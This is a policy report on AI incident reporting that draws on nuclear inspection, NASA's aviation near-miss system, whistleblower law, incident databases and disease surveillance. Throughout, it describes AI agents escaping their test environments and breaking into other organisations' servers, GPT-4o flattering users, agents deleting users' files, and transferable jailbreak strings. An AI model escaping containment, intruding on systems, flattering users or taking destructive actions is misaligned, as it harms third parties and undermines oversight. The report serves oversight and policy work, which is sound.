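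The NRC is now reducing its scrutiny. Its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes changes that cut routine inspection hours by 38%, citing 25 years of safe operation, and says there will be fewer documented findings of very low safety significance. In September the agency proposed a broader overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The agency may be right that many inspections found nothing useful. However, minor findings can also reveal a pattern early, and a good safety record is hard to interpret when the agency is cutting the inspections that helped produce it.

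### What would carry over to AI

A handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, fewer than run American reactors, so peer inspection would be practical among developers. It would be much harder among the many thousands of businesses that deploy their models. Developers also compete with each other more directly than most power companies do. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would see commercially valuable secrets, whereas an engineer visiting another company's nuclear plant mostly sees familiar equipment.

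The Davis-Besse warning was so valuable because reactors are similar, and every plant with that valve and those instructions was exposed to the same failure. AI developers' models differ from one another in ways the developers keep secret. But developers share suppliers, and Irregular's tests led to break-ins by both Anthropic's and Google's models within a few months. Irregular was in much the same position as Babcock & Wilcox, and requiring such suppliers to warn all their customers promptly would be one of the easier nuclear lessons to apply.

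Shared reputation gave power companies a reason to police each other. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other", because another Three Mile Island anywhere could have closed plants everywhere. AI developers feel some of this pressure, and Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement. But a customer who loses confidence in one developer can switch to another within minutes, so a developer may also gain customers when a rival fails.

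A bigger difference is that a reactor cannot run without a licence, and the NRC can order it to shut down. Companies take INPO's private criticism seriously because ignoring it may lead to action by the regulator and higher insurance premiums. No American developer needs a federal licence to train or release a model, so a peer inspector's bad rating would have little effect unless insurers, large customers or a new law attached consequences to it.

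Reactors also change slowly enough for an inspection every two years to be useful. Many American plants have run for 40 years or more, long enough to measure how often a particular pump fails. But AI developers replace their leading models within months, and a new model may get past a barrier that contained its predecessor. An AI inspectorate that visited every two years would miss whole generations of models. Inspectors would need continuous access to records of attempted escapes and overridden alerts, and would have to recalculate the risk whenever the model or its safeguards changed.

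## Reports from insiders

The people who work at a nuclear plant or an AI company see far more of it than a visiting inspector does. One team at OpenAI, for example, saw agents reaching the internet weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Employees can report what they see in two ways. In confidential near-miss reporting, they describe a hazard or a mistake, often their own, to a neutral body that hides their identity. In whistleblowing, they tell an authority or the public that their employer is doing something wrong or hiding it. American aviation has used near-miss reporting for 50 years, but AI laws have so far concentrated on whistleblowers.

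### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

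The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next spring and promised limited leniency to people who used it. Many in aviation were wary because the agency receiving their reports could also punish them. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, that is why the FAA turned to NASA, the space agency, which also researches aviation but has no power over pilots' licences. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976.

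In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes a typical report. A controller told him to remain clear of the airspace around a busy airport, but another radio call drowned out part of the message. He thought the controller had cleared him to enter, and he clipped the corner of the airspace. Nobody was in danger, but the same confusion could have been serious on another day.

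NASA handles such a report in several steps, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out:

1. The pilot fills in a form. A strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the form within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached.
3. If it describes an urgent hazard, the analysts remove identifying details and send an alert to an organisation that can fix the problem.
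4. An analyst may telephone the pilot to clarify what happened.
5. NASA returns the date-stamped strip to the pilot as a receipt, keeps no copy, and eventually destroys the original report.
6. Analysts combine reports of the same event and add some of them to a public database. NASA also prints extracts in a free monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*.

Less than 20% of reports enter the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*.

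The receipt is useful if the FAA learns of the mistake some other way. The agency can still record a violation, but FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises not to fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
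- The pilot sent NASA the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot noticed it or should have noticed it.

Nor can the FAA use the report itself as evidence, except where it concerns a crime or an accident.

### What the reports have achieved

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA had issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Many alerts lead to small repairs, which NASA cannot order and must rely on others to make. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might not recognise in bad weather. NASA says ASRS also contributed to bigger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight, but it concedes that the number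 of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

There is better evidence that confidentiality persuades people to report. In 1997 a freedom-of-information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of its reports. There were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to Christensen (2007). In 2001 the Danish parliament made reporting mandatory, confidential and non-punitive. According to a Danish paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, an early analysis of the new reports found many cases that could have led to aircraft straying onto runways, and the authority and its service providers took action.

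Dekker and Laursen write that reports increased hugely in every system that switched to confidentiality, and that the threat of exposure in court can almost stop them. *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes how American air traffic controllers filed far more reports, and more candid ones, once they had a protected programme of their own. These are before-and-after comparisons, so publicity for a new scheme may explain part of the increase, and they don't show that crashes became rarer.

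The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of events. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, almost certainly because the pandemic grounded many flights. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* quotes a New York Times analysis which found that near misses in the database had more than doubled in a decade. The newspaper could not tell whether flying had become more dangerous or people had reported more.

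Reporting is voluntary, and people who have broken a rule have an extra reason to report. NASA does not verify the reports. The FAA therefore advises against using the data as a general measure of trends but recommends it for finding hazards. One report of a confusing runway marking is useful even if nobody knows how many other pilots the marking has confused.

### Warnings before the Washington collision

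On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Homendy (2026), who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, describes the earlier warnings in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Between February 2020 and October 2024, airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and planes near the airport, or about 18 a year. They filed them through a programme separate from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which held similar reports.

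Radar recorded far more close calls. Helicopters on two nearby routes came within 500 feet of planes using the airport an average of 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. The two figures cover different periods and use different definitions of a close call, but the gap suggests that pilots reported only a minority of these encounters. Reporting can be much more complete for some events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the FAA, probably in part because a bird strike is hard to mistake for anything else.

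The FAA had both the reports and the radar data but did not recognise the danger. One of its automated systems flagged 874 events around the airport in three years, and its reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. After a near collision in 2013, local controllers suggested moving or closing the helicopter route, but neither happened. They also asked the FAA to mark dangerous spots on pilots' charts. It refused, partly because it used the word "hotspots" only for places on the ground.

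Helicopter operators were mostly unaware that their aircraft had been setting off collision alarms in airliners. One changed its procedures when it found out. The organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 were often unaware of the break-ins, and an AI version of ASRS would help them only if somebody passed the reports on. The system would also need an equivalent of radar, such as searches of developers' logs, to reveal what employees had not reported.

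### Who may blow the whistle

ASRS works well for mistakes that everyone would like to fix, but it is less useful to an employee whose managers know about a danger and have decided to say nothing. Whistleblower laws are meant for that situation, and companies also have their own policies. The table compares three sets of legal rules with OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026). The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

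| Rules | Who is covered | Which concerns qualify | Who may hear them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues able to act |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former staff, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, national authorities and the AI Office; the public only in limited cases |
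| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security vulnerabilities | Managers, federal agencies and Congress |
| OpenAI's policy | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Misconduct; any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers, third parties or society | The company and any authority entitled to receive reports |

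Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2025 that this leaves a gap, because a company that releases a model against its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. SB 53, which California passed later that year, partly closes the gap by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. An employee who reports a departure from the framework is therefore reporting a legal violation, and California's general whistleblower law would protect them even if SB 53 doesn't list their job.

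The protection is weaker for dangers that break no rule. If the team that saw agents reaching the internet in May 2026 had wanted to tell the attorney general, SB 53's danger clause would have protected only members who had the right kind of job and reasonable cause to believe that the agents' behaviour posed a catastrophic risk, which requires a very high threshold of harm. The federal bill would have suited them better, since it covers contractors and has no such threshold. It would also stop employers from using contracts to make workers give up these rights.

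The EU's AI Office opened a channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and staff can reply without learning who the person is. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. An engineer in San Francisco can use the channel too, but would probably find it hard to enforce a European right against an American employer.

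### What OpenAI promises its staff

OpenAI's policy is broader than SB 53 in several ways. It prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Staff can use an anonymous hotline or go to an outside authority without telling the company first. Qualifying concerns include weak monitoring, gaps in testing and failure to follow the company's safety framework.

OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from misconduct. If an employee reports harassment or fraud, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, appoints an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. If the employee reports a dangerous model, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can refer the matter to senior executives or a board committee, but under the policy this is not a formal investigation and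 has no deadline. SB 53 separately requires large developers to give covered employees monthly updates on concerns about catastrophic risk or breaches of the law.

This approach makes some sense, because disputes about safety are often honest disagreements, and an investigator looking for a guilty person may not help much. The compliance team's question would also have been worth asking after the alert in June. But the company would be answering the question about itself, and under the policy it can close a case by concluding that the appropriate people made a business decision.

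The policy also lists media leaks as misconduct and taking documents outside the company's systems as theft, unless the law protects it. An employee may therefore be free to describe a danger to a regulator but unsure whether to bring the evidence. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law, protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to officials or lawyers to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

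It also doesn't cover telling the victim. If an employee had known in early July that agents were about to get into Hugging Face's servers, none of the American rules would clearly have protected them for calling Hugging Face directly. In the EU, people can go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest, if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

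### What insiders have revealed

The best-documented cases come from OpenAI, and in most of them the insiders went to the press. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left the company, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the approval of a joint safety board that was supposed to review such releases. Microsoft first denied that the test had used the model and later confirmed that it had. The next month the newspaper reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. Executives had told staff about the breach in April 2023 but had not told the public.

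The public learned of both events more than a year after they happened, whereas the median delay in disclosing the agent incidents of 2026 was 11 days. Insiders may wait to speak out until they have left the company, and until 2024 OpenAI's contracts discouraged former employees from doing so too. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice after Vox reported it in May 2024. Current and former employees of leading AI companies, along with outside researchers, then signed an open letter calling for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

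Confidentiality can also make a dismissal hard to judge. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, says the company fired him in 2024 partly because he had sent board members a memo criticising its security. OpenAI says the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. The dispute also involved the alleged leak of a planning document, which he had shared with outside researchers. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, and neither can a colleague deciding whether to write a similar memo.

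In the German wiki case, outside researchers already had most of the evidence. Reuters' sources revealed how long OpenAI had known and how staff had argued over investigating further, which nobody could have learned from the wiki itself. Going to the press was the quickest way to make this public, but it gives sources the least legal protection. These cases are weak evidence of how well internal channels work, because a complaint that leads a company to fix a problem quietly seldom becomes news.

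### Would aviation's bargain work for AI?

A pilot who reports to NASA gets protection from penalties by the regulator, the FAA. A similar waiver would offer AI engineers little protection, because they have no licence for a regulator to suspend and are more likely to fear their employer. Anonymity would also be harder to provide. Once NASA removes a pilot's name, the report could have come from any of thousands of crews. But anyone who worked at OpenAI would recognise the company, and perhaps the team, from a report about hundreds of agents leaving notes in a store of software packages.

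Proposals for AI therefore tend to offer the bargain to companies, as a safe harbour that protects a developer from some penalties if it reports promptly and candidly. One argument for this is that a regulator loses very little by waiving a fine for an incident it would never have heard about otherwise. No regulator was the first to notice any of the agent incidents in the earlier table.

Suppose a developer finds an incident and thinks there is a one in 10 chance that anyone else will. If the fine is $1 million either way, reporting costs $1 million and silence costs $100,000 on average. The regulator can make reporting cheaper than silence by cutting the fine for prompt reporters to less than $100,000, or by raising the fine for concealment above $10 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so only the discount would work there. But lawsuits and lost customers may cost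 a developer far more than any fine, and the discount does not reduce those losses.

The main objection is that a safe harbour would excuse negligence. A pilot who makes a mistake is usually on the plane, and so has a strong reason to be careful. But a developer that spends too little on containing its agents keeps the savings, while other organisations deal with the break-ins. In August 2026 a reader replied to Accascina's article that it would be hard to persuade lawmakers to give AI companies immunity after a summer of such failures. The reader also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see planes without anyone filing a report, while an AI regulator that relies on voluntary reports has no such check.

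Aviation's own conditions answer part of this objection. They would probably not have covered OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face, because an intrusion into another company's servers is more like an accident than a near miss. The attack is also hard to call wholly inadvertent, since staff had traced an alert to the hacking test in June and let the test continue. But OpenAI had not planned the failed attempt to reach the internet on May 8, and nobody was hurt, so a report by May 18 could have qualified. A developer that runs millions of tests might not keep the required clean record for long, but the rule would reward it for reporting early warnings without excusing the break-ins that followed.

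Aviation also has a scheme for companies, the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. An airline can avoid a fine by reporting its own violation before the regulator finds out, but it has to identify itself, stop the violation immediately and carry out a repair plan that the FAA accepts. This is a better model for AI developers than the pilots' waiver, because the regulator learns which company failed and can check the repair.

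The hardest part to copy may be the 10-day limit, which can run from the date when a pilot should have noticed the violation. For AI developers, this rule would remove the advantage of ignoring an odd log entry, but it could also punish a company for searching its old records. Anthropic found its April break-in in July by reading transcripts it could have read three months earlier. If the 10 days had started in April, Anthropic would have found the break-in too late to be protected, while a competitor that never searched would have had nothing to report. Counting the 10 days from discovery avoids that problem, but only if developers also have to review their logs by a fixed date.

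## Reports from users, victims and outside researchers

People outside an AI company don't risk their jobs by reporting a failure, but they rarely have the evidence to explain it. In late October 2026, agents run by Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models for safety, tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Epoch published its own account, and in mid-November the AI Incident Database listed the case as incident 1828. Epoch did not name the models, because it could not independently confirm which ones were involved.

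Epoch at least knew it was dealing with AI agents and could publish a technical report about them. Most people have to rely on a company's feedback button, a regulator, a journalist or a public database.

### How the public databases work

The AI Incident Database depends on human editors. Anyone can submit a published source, and the editors also search for cases themselves. They treat each source as a "report" and attach it to an "incident", their own short summary of the event. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to start from a primary document, such as a court filing or a regulator's notice, if the public can read it. A later lawsuit or apology becomes another report on the same incident, so if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator then investigates, the database counts one incident.

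This matching prevents much double counting. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the database with 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, or nearly five reports per incident. In one incident, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline reported that 54 workers were treated and another that 24 went to hospital, so a careless reader could have recorded two accidents. Editors were matching reports by hand, and Russo and colleagues built software to suggest likely matches.

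The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automatic. A commercial service collects over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD, a small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the majority label. To find duplicates, software picks the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and another model checks whether any describes the same event.

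The OECD's monitor, *AIM*, is much larger as a result. In mid-November 2026 it showed about 19,027 incidents and hazards, while the AI Incident Database's numbering had reached 1828 (not an exact total, because editors retire some numbers when they merge records). But many of the monitor's entries are not events in the ordinary sense. Of the first ten entries listed for November 13, three were warnings about AI from the US Federal Reserve, the Bank of Italy and a group of experts. The day before, the monitor had recorded a lawsuit over earlier AI incidents as a new incident. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, the lawsuit would normally have counted as a further report on incidents already listed.

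The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository began in 2019 as a private project on reputational risk. It also takes submissions from the public. In *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC asks for the sender's real name, promises confidentiality and says that reviewers check each submission against published criteria. The repository has a wider scope than the other two because it accepts controversies without proven harm. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 of its privacy and ethics cases. Some involved confirmed harm, while others involved only an official investigation or public criticism.

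People who agree that an event belongs in a database may still classify it differently. The AI Incident Database therefore hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to every incident. MIT researchers use language models to fill this gap. Their *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models with expert reviewers to see whether the models can classify incidents as consistently as people do.

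All three collections lack the companies' own records. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that he founded the AI Incident Database expecting companies and governments to contribute, but after eight years they mostly have not. He blames companies' fear of lawsuits. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. Many companies do collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports. He suggests that their lawyers turn these into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could make each company's products safer, but its competitors and the public would learn nothing from it.

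### Why more entries need not mean more harm

Reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had more reports than all of 2024 (Booth, 2026). The database has grown even faster in 2026.

| Period in 2026 | New incident numbers | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| February to April | 109 | 36 |
| May to July | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November | 210 | 60 |

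Part of this growth reflects where the editors looked. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes noticing manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo and then searching the local press for older cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The entries are still valuable because the international press had mostly ignored these cases.

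Incidents can also enter the database years after they happen. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the totals for past years keep changing, so a graph drawn today undercounts incidents in recent years.

Press attention affects the OECD's monitor even more directly. The monitor listed about 17,048 entries in mid-September and 19,027 two months later, an increase of about 34 a day. Journalists had been writing about escaped agents all summer, and an editor who would once have ignored a minor chatbot failure might now publish it. Attention can also fall while harm grows, because deepfake scams become less newsworthy as they become more common. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted the monitor's stories into 14 themes and found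 that some were receiving a shrinking share of coverage.

The biggest problem is that nobody publishes a count of AI use comparable to aviation's passenger miles, so incidents cannot be converted into a rate. Aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. If AI incidents rose by 50% in a year while use tripled, the rate per use would have halved. It is also unclear what to count, since a conversation with a chatbot, an hour of an agent's work and a decision about a loan carry very different risks.

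The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this may only mean that newspapers are printing more stories about share prices and data centres. Incident databases are good evidence that a kind of failure has happened and of who reported it, but poor evidence of how common it is.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Users can notice some failures quickly. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised bad ideas, and OpenAI later said it had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users posted examples online over the weekend. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring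 the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had done well in automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update.

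None of those numbers measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk, but the company's pre-release tests did not check for it. The trial could not fill the gap, because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users who gave flattering answers a thumbs-up were contributing to the problem and making it harder to detect.

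OpenAI said afterwards it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the test results are good, and would give more weight to testers' impressions.

OpenAI recognised this failure three days after the first release, compared with a median of more than two months for the agent incidents of 2026. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, the change was sudden, and anyone could see it by asking for an opinion on a silly business plan. If the model had become slightly more flattering each month, users would have had no obvious moment to complain.

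The people who complained had recognised the flattery, but someone whose delusions the model was confirming had less reason to object. Atherton lists an allegation that GPT-4o reinforced a California man's delusions before he attempted suicide in March 2025, a month before the update. That case entered the database more than a year later. Withdrawing the April update could not have helped him, and the speed of the withdrawal is weak evidence of how quickly anyone would notice the more serious harm.

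### Reporting flaws before they cause harm

Outside researchers look for failures deliberately, and software security has an established way of handling what they find. A researcher who discovers a weakness tells the company that makes the program and keeps the weakness secret for an agreed time, often 90 days. The company writes a patch, and both sides then publish details of the weakness. A public catalogue called CVE gives each weakness a number, so everyone can tell whether they are discussing the same one.

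Longpre and colleagues (2025), a large group of researchers in machine learning, security and law, proposed something similar for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They define a "flaw" as any condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This includes many problems that security teams would not call vulnerabilities, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. Their plan has three parts.

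A standard report states which system and version the researcher tested, when, what happened, which policy it violated and how to reproduce it. It also covers how common and severe the flaw is and who it could harm. A developer can then sort hundreds of reports without having to ask each sender for basic facts.

**Legal protection.** Companies' terms of service often forbid the probing that finds flaws, so a tester may lose their account or receive a lawyer's letter. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to act against researchers who follow published rules, such as avoiding harm to real users and protecting any private data they find. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to use the main anti-hacking law to charge people for good-faith security research. But a test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may not count as security research, and the policy does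 not stop a company from suing. The researchers who found agents' messages on the German wiki faced less risk because they were reading public pages.

A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer and deployer likely to have the same flaw. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used freely available models to develop strings of apparently meaningless text that make a chatbot answer harmful requests, and found that the same strings could work on ChatGPT and other companies' chatbots. Reporting this to only one company would have left the others exposed.

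Routing is also where AI differs most from ordinary software.

| | Software vulnerability | AI flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | Usually the maker of the program | Perhaps the model's developer, the deployer, or several rival developers |
| Can others reproduce it? | Usually, with the same version and settings | Sometimes only in a small share of attempts |
| What fixes it | A patch | Retraining, a filter or new instructions, any of which may work only partly |
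| What happens after publication | Users install the patch | Attackers may reword the same trick |

Developers may fail to reproduce a flaw that appears only occasionally. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a researcher's question in 2% of attempts. A developer who tries the question 20 times has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of seeing nothing wrong, and might close the report. After a repair, the developer would need about 150 attempts in a row without a dangerous answer to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 2%. Researchers should therefore report how many times they tried the question, as well as how many times the flaw appeared.

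The lack of a reliable patch also makes it harder to decide when to publish. A deadline puts pressure on the developer, but if nobody knows how to remove the flaw, publishing the details mainly helps people who want to exploit it. A coordination centre could tell deployers enough to protect themselves and hold back the exact wording of the attack.

Some developers may worry that a person caught misusing a model will claim to have been testing it. The rules can reduce this risk by requiring testers to report promptly and by limiting what they may do with the model's answers. A criminal who sent no report and used the answers to rob someone would not qualify.

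McGregor recommends that governments begin with AI security incidents, because agencies already know how to share security data and companies are used to it. He may well be right that this is politically easier. But companies and governments are already best equipped to handle security incidents, and starting there would leave out cases such as a chatbot that flatters its users or a benefit that is wrongly refused.

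### Complaints about harms that leave no trace in the logs

Suppose a city uses an AI system to read payslips from people applying for housing benefit. The system mistakes one woman's annual bonus for monthly pay and rejects her application. The model developer's log shows a document going in and a number coming out, and the city's log shows an applicant who earns too much. Only she knows her real salary, so unless she complains, nobody has a reason to check.

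If an AI system misreads a woman's payslip, she will probably complain about the resulting decision rather than about AI, because the decision letter may not mention AI. If she appeals and wins, a clerk corrects her income and closes the file. The same mistake could affect hundreds of other people, and many of them won't appeal. Her complaint helps them only if the clerk also records which system read the payslip and sends this to someone who can check the other cases.

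Reporters cover cases like this, but usually when they are dramatic or unusual. Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026 includes the cases of a woman in Tennessee who reportedly spent months in jail after a facial recognition error, and a licensing department in Washington state whose AI phone system reportedly failed to serve callers in Spanish. Reporters are less likely to cover someone losing a month's benefit payments.

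In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the UK government to start incident reporting with its own AI systems. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, gives wrongly revoked benefits as an example of a failure the responsible department might not hear about. He proposes extending the government's register of algorithms so that public bodies could also report when one went wrong. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, likewise suggests linking incident reports to registers of government AI systems. A benefits office knows how many decisions each system has made, so it could calculate an error rate, which can't be done from the public databases.

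In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose making reporting mandatory for a narrow range of severe events and letting users and companies report lesser harms voluntarily. They warn that broad or vague duties can fill a system with poor reports. The woman in the example would rely on voluntary reporting, which would have to be simple enough for someone who has never heard of the model's developer.

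Complaints also need to reach someone who can stop the system. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple automated calculation, not AI, but it failed in a similar way. From 2016 it spread people's annual income evenly across the year and demanded money back from welfare recipients whose earnings had varied. People soon complained, and the national ombudsman reported on the scheme in April 2017. But the ombudsman could only make recommendations, and the government kept using the unlawful method until November 2019.

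The EU's AI Act lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to the national authority. But the Act's high-risk rules, which cover decisions on public benefits, have been postponed until December 2027. Until then, an applicant whom a city has denied benefits will find it hard to name a rule in the Act that the city has broken.

### Models that no developer is watching

If a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can search its own records when a complaint arrives. But some companies publish a model's weights, which lets anyone download the model and run it privately. The developer of such an "open-weight" model receives no transcripts, so it cannot see what people do with it.

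*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) summarises a memo the two wrote for the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, in response to New York's RAISE Act, which applies to developers of models that took enormous amounts of computing to train. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that changed its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang consider this more concerning than OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. They argue that the danger depends on how independently an agent acts, where people use it and what tools it has, and that a threshold based on training cost measures none of these.

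The comparison is debatable because the worm was a demonstration by researchers, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face. But a worm running on stolen computers would still be harder to monitor, because no company would have records like those OpenAI could match against Hugging Face's after the attack. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* adds that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

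Some agents on people's own computers fall between these cases because they send text to a developer's model over the internet but act on local files. In two incidents that Atherton lists, Google's Antigravity reportedly deleted a user's entire drive, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork allegedly deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. A developer might have a record of the command but not know that the photographs mattered or that the user had no other copy. According to Matias and Zhang, people had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and half of the agents downloaded were designed to work in unconstrained environments.

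Matias and Zhang propose that incident reporting cover the whole supply chain. For an open-weight model, this could mean reports from the site that hosts the model, the company that builds an agent around it, the cloud provider and the business that uses the agent. Each would see only part of an incident, and if someone runs the model at home, the hosting site might be the only one of them involved. Matias and Zhang also argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they call for systems that make reporting less burdensome and for strong rules on conflicts of interest.

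One advantage of open weights for investigators is that anyone can download the same version of a model and try to reproduce a failure, without needing the developer's permission or worrying that an update has replaced the model. But Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, so investigators can't simply rely on a model's explanation of what happened.

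Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o for every ChatGPT user in about a day. If Moonshot found a similar fault in Kimi K3, it could publish a corrected version and a warning, but anyone who had downloaded the old version could keep using it.

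## Finding patterns in many reports, as public health does

A woman who loses her housing benefit because an AI system misread her payslip can't tell whether the same thing has happened to anyone else. A doctor whose patient falls ill after taking a new drug has a similar problem, because one case could easily be a coincidence. Public health agencies therefore collect many cases and look for a signal, a pattern that is unlikely to be chance and deserves investigation. They either wait for reports to arrive (passive surveillance) or search records for cases (active surveillance).

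### Five ways of watching for disease

| Method | How it works | Main weakness | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifiable diseases | The law requires doctors and laboratories to report every case of a listed disease | Misses anything that isn't on the list | Legal duties to report critical safety incidents |
| Sentinel sites | A few chosen clinics count and test patients with certain symptoms in the same way every week | Misses rare illnesses | A panel of offices that regularly checked their AI systems' decisions |
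| Passive reports | Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected harm from drugs and vaccines | Most harm goes unreported | Complaint forms and AI incident databases |
| Active searches | Analysts look through medical records for illnesses that follow a treatment | Finds only what the records contain | Anthropic's search of its test transcripts |
| News-based alerts | Editors and software scan the press and the web for signs of an outbreak | Depends on press attention | The OECD's monitor |

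Sentinel sites may be the most useful of these for AI developers and regulators to copy. If 50 benefits offices each checked a random sample of AI decisions every month, they could calculate an error rate, because they would know how many decisions they had checked and how many were wrong.

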